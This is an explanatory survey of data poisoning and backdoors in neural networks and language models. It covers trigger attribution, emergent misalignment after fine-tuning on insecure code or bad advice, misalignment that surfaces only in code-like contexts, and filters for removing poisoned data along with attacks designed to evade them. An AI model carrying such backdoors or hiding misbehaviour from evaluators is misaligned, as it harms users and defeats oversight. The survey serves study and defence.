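The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The last two terms come from a penalty on large weights. A feature that the network represents strongly needs only a small weight to change the output, so its penalty is small. The task affects the whole request and the format of the answer, while the trigger is a single name, so a should be much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500.

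Setting both derivatives to zero gives

k(1 − t − g) = (a + qm)·t = c·g

The ratio of t to g is therefore c/(a + qm). Without clean data it is 1,500/50, so the task gets 30 times as much of the trait as the trigger. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm))

An everyday question to the fine-tuned model may contain the name but not the number task, so only g affects the answer. With these constants, the formulas give:

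| Poisoned lists (k) | Clean lists (m) | Match (q) | Attributed to task (t) | Attributed to trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Adding more poisoned examples without clean data changes almost nothing, because they don't help the model separate the two features. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) doesn't help either. If there are too few poisoned examples, g stays low no matter how much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German at about 500 poisoned lists and never did at 400.

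Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the German instruction shifts the original model's internal activity. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activity moved 100 units in that direction for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In the mixture-trained model, it moved 600 units for Michael and very little for other names.

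The regression model leaves several results unexplained. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones, although the formula limits g to about 0.03 in that case. The optimiser also matters, since plain gradient descent never transmitted the German habit. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments only fine-tuned two small models, nearly always by training small sets of added weights, on data made for the purpose. Nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

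### Why the poison count can still look constant

The formula also suggests why clean data made so little difference in the experiments with near-constant poison counts. Once qm is much larger than c, its last term vanishes and

g ≈ 1 / (1 + c/k)

which depends only on the poison count. With 5,000 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 100,000 to a million raises g only from 0.760 to 0.768. This assumes that the penalty stays fixed and that the trigger never appears in clean data. If the penalty grew in proportion to the dataset, as it does when a program averages the loss over examples, the fraction would matter again.

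Souly and colleagues' experiments always included plenty of clean data. Their pretraining sets were almost entirely ordinary text, and in the Llama experiments the refusals without the trigger provided the contrast. The harmless instructions had little to do with harmful requests, so their q was probably near zero, and the formula predicts that their number hardly matters. It also predicts that adding refusals would strengthen the backdoor.

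Too much clean data can still weaken the poison. When Clarke and colleagues mixed 500 poisoned lists with 25,000 clean ones, they got German answers in 10% and 24% of cases in two runs. With 200,000 clean lists, the rates were 0% and 2%. They noticed that the rate fell once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. The 250 gibberish documents were spread much more thinly than that and still worked, perhaps because each one showed the behaviour explicitly, whereas a list of numbers contains only a faint trace of it.

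### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

The worst behaviour in the reward-hacking examples was gaming tasks, but when a user asked for quick ways to make money, one of the fine-tuned models suggested identity theft and human trafficking. This spread from narrow bad data to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) limits the term to behaviour outside the subject of the training data and excludes answers that are bad only because the model has become less capable.

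Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct answers to the same questions did not cause it. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features from a set of 2.1 million. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answers changed.

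The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because this makes all the bad answers more likely at once. Similarly, in the two-patch model of image classification, the examples in a class all contributed to one signal coefficient. But the persona feature also affects answers on other subjects, so fine-tuning on bad answers about one subject can damage answers about others.

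Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which is better evidence that they come from pretraining.

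### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples (4,500) were insecure. Because the total was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether the fraction or the number of bad examples matters.

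The toxic persona feature was more sensitive to bad data than the model's behaviour was. When 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A newer study suggests what the score may have missed.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual test questions in two ways, either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. These were the shares of misaligned answers:

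| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The clean conversations hid the misalignment but did not remove it. Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, some misalignment appeared under the Python format. Average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined.

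Training on 75% insecure code caused visible misalignment in Wang and colleagues' study, while 90% caused almost none in the newer study. The clean data probably explains much of the difference, although the two groups also scored answers differently. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so nothing in the request showed which kind of answer would follow. In the newer study, the code was always insecure and the conversations were always helpful, so the model could learn to limit its misbehavior to contexts that looked like code.

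Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test with clean data that was closer to the poison. They added toxic ingredients to fish recipes and left the other recipes unchanged. With 20% of the recipes poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to plain questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

In these experiments, insecure code alone already makes the models broadly misaligned, so clean data mainly restricts the misbehaviour to a particular context. In homeopathic learning, the poison alone has little visible effect, and adding clean data makes the effect appear. The same process could produce both results, depending on whether the model first learns the trait for everything it does or only for the training task. Clarke and colleagues found both patterns in their image classifier. On patched images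 of 0 to 4, the backdoor worked with or without clean data, and the clean images only stopped the errors on unpatched ones.

Training on clean data after the poison seems to work better than mixing the two. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. They did not test the model with prompts that resembled the poison. Dubiński and colleagues ran that test after 10,000 clean conversations and found that 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on plain questions but far below the rates for mixtures.

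None of these shares is a general threshold. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was mostly in the largest ones. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the training task.

### Inspecting examples one at a time

A reviewer who reads the poisoned number lists will see only numbers. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that having a language model judge each document can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

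A more careful reviewer might fine-tune a test model on the suspicious examples alone. In the German experiment, that test would have found a backdoor rate of 0% for the same 5,000 lists that produced a rate of 72.0% in the full mixture. The reviewer would also need to fine-tune the test model on clean examples of the same task without the trigger, but may not know which feature is the trigger.

Ranking examples by their influence on the model has a different problem. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked examples this way for emergent misalignment and concluded that sorting training data into benign and malign is too simple. In an extreme case from the regression model, with 5,000 poisoned and 1,500 clean lists, one more clean list raises g by about ten times as much as one more poisoned list, since the ratio of the two effects is (k/(a + m))² when q = 1. A ranking by influence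 on the backdoor would therefore put harmless examples at the top.

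## How a language model's general quality falls as the corrupted share grows

The language-model experiments so far mostly measured planted behaviours, but poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage and studied how it grows with the corrupted fraction ε.

### Perplexity and the poisoned share

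Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a public collection of web pages. Each poisoned sequence imitated a chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The assistant replied with random text in one version and with a French translation of an English document in the other. They inserted these sequences at random positions and measured the corrupted share, ε, as a fraction of tokens. They used larger shares than Souly and colleagues used for backdoors because they wanted a measurable fall in overall quality.

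For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same size on the same number of tokens. They then compared the two on held-out clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.05 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison gets rarer. Halving ε cuts Δ by 75% if a is 2, by 50% if a is 1 and by only 29% if a is 0.5.

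The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started at about 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. When each model had used the training budget that an older scaling rule assigns to its size, both a and C were higher in larger models. These budgets ranged from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

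Every poisoned sequence contained the trigger, so a model could in principle produce the gibberish or the French only in triggered chats and lose little quality on ordinary text. Some decline is still hard to avoid, because at an equal total number of tokens, the poisoned model has trained on a fraction ε fewer clean ones. Removing a small share of the clean text should raise the loss roughly in proportion to that share, regardless of what the model learns from the poison.

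### Why the exponent should be a whole number

Training on poisoned data minimises a mixture of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − ε)·L_clean(θ) + ε·L_poison(θ)

Take a single parameter θ. Suppose that the clean loss has its minimum at θ₀, with curvature H, and that the poison loss has slope g at that point. For small ε, the slope of the mixture near θ₀ is about H(θ − θ₀) + εg. Setting this to zero gives

θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/H

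The parameter therefore moves in proportion to ε. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of the movement:

rise in clean loss ≈ ½H(θ − θ₀)² ≈ ε²g²/(2H)

For example, let the clean loss be ½θ² and the poison loss ½(θ − 10)². If a share ε of the training data is poisoned, the average loss is lowest at θ = 10ε, where the clean loss is 50ε². Doubling the poisoned share from 1% to 2% therefore quadruples the clean loss, from 0.005 to 0.02.

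Halder and colleagues proved the same for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth enough to have a power series and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so Δ is almost equal to the rise in loss when both are small, and a should be 2. Clean accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's classifier changed only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share, for much the same reason.

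Training usually stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, so the loss still has a slope at that point. A parameter shift proportional to ε can then change the loss in proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of 1. A theory that assumes a smooth loss allows an exponent of 1 or 2, or a sum of the two terms, but not a true power law with an exponent such as 1.3.

### A cut-off that also discards signal

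Halder and colleagues obtain fractional powers from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. The idea already works for a simple average. Suppose a learner wants the mean of a quantity U that is always at least 1 and has the tail

P(U > u) = u^(−q)

with q above 1. The smaller q is, the more of the mean comes from rare large values. An attacker could shift a plain average without limit, so the learner clips every value to the range from −τ to τ. If the attacker submits −τ each time, the poison lowers the average by about ετ. Clipping the genuine values lowers it too, by

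τ^(−(q−1)) / (q − 1)

A higher cut-off τ keeps more of the signal but gives the poison more influence. The sum of the two errors is smallest at τ = ε^(−1/q). At that point both errors are proportional to ε^(1−1/q), and the squared error is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). With q = 3, and ignoring smaller terms, the numbers are:

| ε | Best cut-off τ | Error from clipping | Error from poison | Squared total error |
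|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.00485 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.000225 |

Making the poison ten times rarer reduces the squared error about 22-fold, compared with 100-fold in the smooth case. The fractional power appears because the best cut-off depends on ε. With a fixed cut-off, the squared error would contain only whole powers of ε.

Statisticians know this trade-off well. *Improved covariance estimation* (2022) bounds the same two errors for the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a variant of the trimmed mean does about as well as any method can when the data have heavy tails and an adversary corrupts some of the data. A better averaging method is therefore unlikely to restore the ε² rule.

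### Few or many examples per parameter

Halder and colleagues modelled the trade-off with a linear regression that has P parameters and n examples. Each example carries information about one randomly chosen parameter, so the problem splits into P separate ones. The sizes of the clean examples have a tail with exponent q, and the label of each poisoned example is wrong by an amount proportional to the cut-off. The learner uses the best cut-off for each ε. With k poisoned examples in total, each parameter receives k/P of them on average.

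If there is far more data than there are parameters, every parameter receives many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each parameter by about ετ, and ignoring constants the excess loss is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

as in the averaging example. At the best cut-off it scales as ε^(2−2/q).

If each parameter has only a few clean examples and ε is small, most parameters receive no poison at all. A share of about k/P receives one poisoned example. Too little clean data opposes it, so it moves the parameter by an amount of order τ and adds a squared error of order τ². Averaged over all parameters, this contributes a term proportional to ετ². The clipping error is proportional to the chance that a genuine example exceeds the cut-off, which is τ^(−q). The sum

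τ^(−q) + ετ²

is smallest when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), and it then scales as ε^(q/(q+2)).

The exponent thus depends on which limit comes first:

| Order of limits | Exponent | Value at q = 3 | Damage when ε falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/P grows without limit, then ε goes to zero | 2 − 2/q | 1.33 | Falls about 22-fold |
| ε goes to zero while n/P stays fixed | q/(q + 2) | 0.6 | Falls about 4-fold |

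Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as data per parameter shrank. For q below about 1.24, the exponent is instead higher when there is little data per parameter.

Which exponent applies depends on the poison count relative to the number of parameters, not on the corrupted fraction alone. Halder and colleagues expect the first exponent roughly when k is above P, or equivalently when ε is above P/n. If the poison becomes rare enough while the model and dataset stay the same, the damage follows the second exponent and shrinks more slowly than the first would predict, at least for q above 1.24.

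### From the solvable model to pretraining

Halder and colleagues offer the link to real language models as a hypothesis. In their account, training time plays the part of the cut-off. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, gradient descent covers a share

1 − e^(−λT)

of the distance to the minimum in time T. Directions with λ far below 1/T have hardly moved by then, so stopping at time T works like a cut-off on 1/λ. Longer training picks up more of the clean signal in these flat directions, but it also gives the poison more influence there. If the clean error still left at time T shrinks as T^(−β) and the poison's influence grows as T^γ, with β above γ, balancing the two gives

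a = 2β/(β + γ)

They checked one part of this in a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. The share of directions with curvature below λ was roughly proportional to λ^0.3 at the smallest curvatures they could resolve, so 1/λ does seem to have a heavy tail. They did not measure how the clean signal and the poison are spread over these directions. Under their simplest assumptions about both, an exponent of 0.3 gives a ≈ 1.13.

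The timing is a weaker point. The fractional power requires runs with less poison to last longer, with T proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The experiments compared models at about the same number of tokens. At a fixed T, the theory gives a rise in loss of the form

Aε + Bε²

If A and B are both positive, the slope of this curve on a log-log plot is between 1 and 2, and it is exactly 1.5 where the two terms are equal, whatever β and γ are. The exponents above 1 in the larger models could therefore come from a gradual change from linear to quadratic growth rather than a fractional power law. Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs ended near the balance point. Lengthening the runs as ε falls and checking whether the predicted power appears would be a better test.

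The results for smaller models are harder to explain. The theory gives an exponent of 0 by comparing each value of ε at a different training time. At a fixed time, the formula cannot give an exponent below 1 unless one of its terms is negative. An exponent below 1 would fit the case with few examples per parameter, but by raw count the smallest model had the most data per parameter, with 64 tokens compared with 21 for the 774-million-parameter model. Halder and colleagues suggest that larger models may effectively have more data per parameter, since the fits for those models were more stable at small ε, but nobody has measured the effective number of parameters on which this explanation depends.

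### Damage that an average hides

A small change in average perplexity can hide serious errors on one subject. Suppose poisoned documents raise the loss by 1 nat on a subject that makes up 0.1% of the test text. Perplexity on that subject becomes 2.7 times as high, but the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats and overall perplexity by 0.1%.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a training dataset, trained language models on it and gave them prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the misinformation made up only 0.001% of the dataset, but harmful answers increased by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

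A poisoned share of 0.001% would probably also have no detectable effect on Halder and colleagues' measure. If 1% poison raised perplexity by 5%, and the increase were proportional to the poisoned share (an exponent of 1), then 0.001% would raise it by 0.005%.

Unlike a backdoor, this damage doesn't depend on a secret trigger, so a tester could find it by asking about the right medical subjects, but it is hard to know which subjects those are. The 4.8% increase comes from prompts chosen to provoke bad answers and may differ for the questions that doctors and patients normally ask.

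Alber and colleagues proposed checking the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and other entities. According to the review, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged answers that are harmful, was 85.7%, so about one flagged answer in five was a false alarm. The check needs no access to the training data, but it works only for claims about relations in the graph.

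## Finding and removing poisoned examples

A defender can try to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain the model, whereas checking the model's answers leaves them in the training set. Keeping only low-loss examples is an unreliable way to remove the poison because networks often quickly fit examples that share a trigger. Reading the data doesn't expose examples that are harmless on their own. But a shared trigger also tends to give poisoned examples similar internal representations, and several filters look for a group of examples with this similarity.

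### The direction of greatest variance

The best-known of these filters comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the filter takes the outputs of a late hidden layer for every training example with that label, subtracts their average and finds v, the direction in which these vectors vary most. An example's score is

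((h − h̄)·v)²

where h is its vector and h̄ is the class average. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned. The defender then trains a new network on the rest.

Let ε_c be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, as opposed to ε, the share of the whole training set. Suppose the average poisoned vector lies a distance δ from the average clean one. The overall average then sits ε_cδ from the clean average and (1 − ε_c)δ from the poisoned one, so the variance along the line between them rises by

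(1 − ε_c)(ε_cδ)² + ε_c((1 − ε_c)δ)² = ε_c(1 − ε_c)δ²

Let σ² be the clean variance in the most variable direction. The poison reliably determines v only if it adds more than about σ², so for small ε_c the shift δ must exceed about

σ/√ε_c

To be detectable, the shift must be 10σ when 1% of the class is poisoned. Language-model training data has no classes, so the poisoned share is calculated over the whole dataset. For 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, that share is 0.00025%, and the shift would have to be about 632σ.

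Tran and colleagues proved a guarantee with a larger margin. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and the shift δ satisfies δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε_c, then there is a cut-off along v with less than a share ε_c of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε_c of the poisoned ones within it. When ε_c is 1%, this requires a shift of about 24.5σ. The proof doesn't assume that the two groups' distributions have any particular shape.

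The filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, which don't separate poisoned examples from clean ones well enough. It works better on hidden-layer activations because the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) tests a filter that removes poisoned images from the training data. In the main experiments, 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger were added to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, making up about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Before filtering, the trained network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images with the trigger. The filter left at most 57 poisoned images and usually fewer than ten. After retraining on the filtered data, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label about as often as an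 unpoisoned network did, even in the run with 57 left.

### Whitening the clean data

The filter fails when the class varies most in a direction unrelated to the poison. Suppose the clean vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poisoned and shifted by 8 in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 4, but the variance in the first is 100. The filter therefore uses the first direction, where the poisoned examples look like all the others.

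Dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation solves this problem. The clean variance becomes 1 in every direction, and the second direction stands out with a variance of 4. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) bases a filter on this rescaling, which is called whitening.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would also shrink the direction that the poison has stretched. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates of the average and covariance of the clean examples, which a small share of corrupted examples can't distort much. It then scores each example by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary too much.

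Hayase and colleagues added truck images with the label "deer" to the 5,000 deer in CIFAR-10 and measured the attack success rate after each filter:

| Trigger | Poison count (ε) | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 (1%) | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 (0.5%) | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 (0.25%) | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels per training image, all three at test time | 500 (1%) | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
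| Faint wave pattern | 500 (1%) | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

Splitting the trigger over three pixels spreads the poison over several directions, which hides it from a filter that checks only one. With 125 poisoned images, filtering with spectral signatures made the attack more successful. Hayase and colleagues explain that the filter removed clean images of deer instead of poisoned images. But it removed fewer than 200 images, so chance may account for part of the increase.

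With whitening, the required shift also grows more slowly as the poisoned share shrinks. If the clean and poisoned examples are each normally distributed and the filter knows the right direction, a shift of about 5 standard deviations separates them well enough to meet Tran and colleagues' guarantee when 1% of examples are poisoned. When 250 in 100 million are poisoned, about 9 is enough. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a similar result for SPECTRE with perfect estimates. The required shift is at most a constant times √log(1/ε_c), which grows far more slowly than 1/√ε_c as the poisoned share ε_c shrinks.

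But good estimates need a lot of data. The guarantee for the robust covariance estimate requires a number of examples that grows as d²/ε_c², where d is the number of dimensions. For 250 poisoned examples in 100 million, 1/ε_c² alone is 160 billion. Even CIFAR-10 has too few images for the hidden layer's 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to far fewer directions. No fixed number of directions worked in every experiment. Using too few can exclude the one that contains the poison, and using too many makes the covariance estimate unreliable.

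### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Attackers who expect a filter can design their poison to avoid it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and could remove 135 images. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half for the pair where it did best. The network's internal representations of the poisoned and clean images hardly differed.

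*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters against attacks on the overall accuracy of linear classifiers. Two filters measured an example's distance from its class average, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the class averages. The other three used the example's loss, its distance to its nearest neighbours, and how much of it lay outside the directions in which the data varies most. This last filter resembles spectral signatures but checks for poison in the directions of least variance.

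"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes attacks designed to evade filters that remove anomalous training examples. These attacks added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data and raised the test error from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. None of the older attacks tested in the paper could evade the filters. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know.

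Their attacks placed many poisoned examples close together, so each one had near neighbours and looked normal to that filter. For the other filters, they searched for the most harmful positions that would still pass. High-dimensional data leaves plenty of room for this. If clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 directions, a typical one lies about 100 from its class average. An attacker can place all the poisoned examples at that same distance in a single direction. If they make up 3% of the class, the class average moves by 3 standard deviations in that direction. Spectral signatures would easily catch this attack, since it adds about 290 to the variance in that direction, but a filter based on distance alone would miss it.

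### A trigger as an ordinary feature

A more basic objection applies to every filter. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. A dataset in which many cats wear hats is unusual but possible, so the data alone can't show whether an attacker added the hats.

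Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers tends to make CIFAR-10 classifiers predict "deer". A filter that removed every feature of this kind would also remove useful training data.

Each existing defence relies on an assumption, stated or not. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples can be separated by their internal representations in the network. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest of the features that appear in the same number of examples.

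To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output for the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The strength at k is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such example helps. A successful backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without poison and responds strongly with all of it. If a natural feature were stronger still, it would itself make a better backdoor. That is a reasonable defence of the assumption, but deleting a strong natural feature could still harm accuracy on a rare kind of genuine example.

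Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that example from which other examples were in the training set. The filter then looks for the group of examples that most strongly raise the outputs on one another. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin relative to the formulas' errors, this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Finding the group is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximate search and usually removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

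In one test, 1.5% of the images had an added trigger and a changed label. Accuracy on triggered images was 19.9% without a filter, 20.2% with SPECTRE, 31.0% with spectral signatures and 85.1% with the proposed method. Across eight settings, the proposed method restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing method from Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better in six settings and worse in the other two.

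The assumption failed in one setting with 5% poison. Half the poison was enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding another poisoned example changed nothing and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which subset size to use. Because the method tests examples in mixtures, it could in principle detect poison that is harmless in isolation. However, training 100,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible.

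### Poison that leaves little curvature

A defender can also look for the trigger by measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the input. If a backdoor makes the loss curve sharply in one direction, that direction may reveal the trigger. But Granziol (2026) showed in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that an effective backdoor can produce almost no such curvature.

The proof uses kernel regression, in which each training example influences the output on nearby inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the influence of an example at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the width of the kernel. A cluster of poisoned examples with the same label therefore creates a bump in the output. If the poison raises the output on a triggered test input by Δ, the slope there is Δr/ℓ², and the main contribution to the curvature of squared loss is the square of the slope:

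Δ²r²/ℓ⁴

The curvature therefore grows with the square of the attack's effect, and a backdoor can start to work before its curvature stands out from that of the clean data. The backdoor is even harder to detect when the triggered input lies very close to the poison, because a bump, unlike a linear model, has a flat top. For a bump of height 1 and width ℓ = 1, reducing the input's distance from the poison from r = 1 to r = 0.1 increases the effect Δ from 0.61 to 0.995 but reduces the curvature from 0.37 to 0.01.

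The formula leaves out a second term, which is zero only if the output matches the label used to calculate the loss. Near the top of the bump, this term is almost the same in every direction, so it wouldn't reveal the trigger either.

Distance here is between the network's representations of inputs, and triggered images can end up very close together. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the average for each of the nine non-target classes was 5.1 to 6.2 from the target class's average. Adding the trigger to their images reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8, while a typical clean image of the target class was about 2.2 from the target average. A shift this small would probably also be hard to detect with spectral signatures in that layer.

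In experiments with a 110-layer image network, the attack began to work at poisoned fractions too low for the trigger to be visible in the direction of greatest curvature. How easily people could see a trigger did not reliably predict how clearly it would appear in that direction, since a subtle warping of the whole image left a clear grid pattern there even when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

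Granziol also tested a defence that doesn't require finding the poison. It adds a penalty to the loss, (κ/2)‖∇ₓL‖² averaged over the examples, which discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in the input. In the kernel model, this provably reduces the network's ability to fit the training data, including the genuine labels. With 2% poison and random crops and flips of the images, the results were:

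| Penalty κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Cropping and flipping the images did little to stop the attack without the penalty. Combined with the penalty, they could almost stop it, but accuracy was then nearly 6 points lower than with the weakest penalty in the table. Longer training restored most of the accuracy, but it also restored most of the backdoor. Granziol describes some of the resulting networks as immune to poisoning, which is too strong given how easily the attack came back.

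The theory doesn't fully explain the protection either. Granziol argues that the penalty acts like a larger kernel width ℓ and so makes it harder to hide poison near the top of the bump. But a larger ℓ makes the top wider and flatter, which should make poison easier to hide. The loss of fitting ability is a more likely explanation.

Limiting what a classifier can fit may even help attacks on overall accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation sometimes made their attacks more harmful because the classifier could no longer fit the few poisoned examples. This resembles the linear backdoor model, in which poisoned examples harmed the clean alignment more when they fell further short of their target.

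### Reconstructing the trigger rule

A trigger can be more complicated than a fixed patch or phrase. It might be a writing style or a rule that only the attacker knows, so that blocking one triggered input doesn't help with the next. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could install a rule that the defender cannot work out, much as nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key.

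Let V(x) be 1 if an input triggers the backdoor and 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the labels, meaning that the attacker's response goes with inputs for which V(x) = 1 and normal responses go with the rest. The proof is short. Take the trained model and define

h(x) = 1 if the model gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor works, the trained model h agrees with the rule V on most inputs, including new ones, so the training procedure has learned V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn V equally well. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

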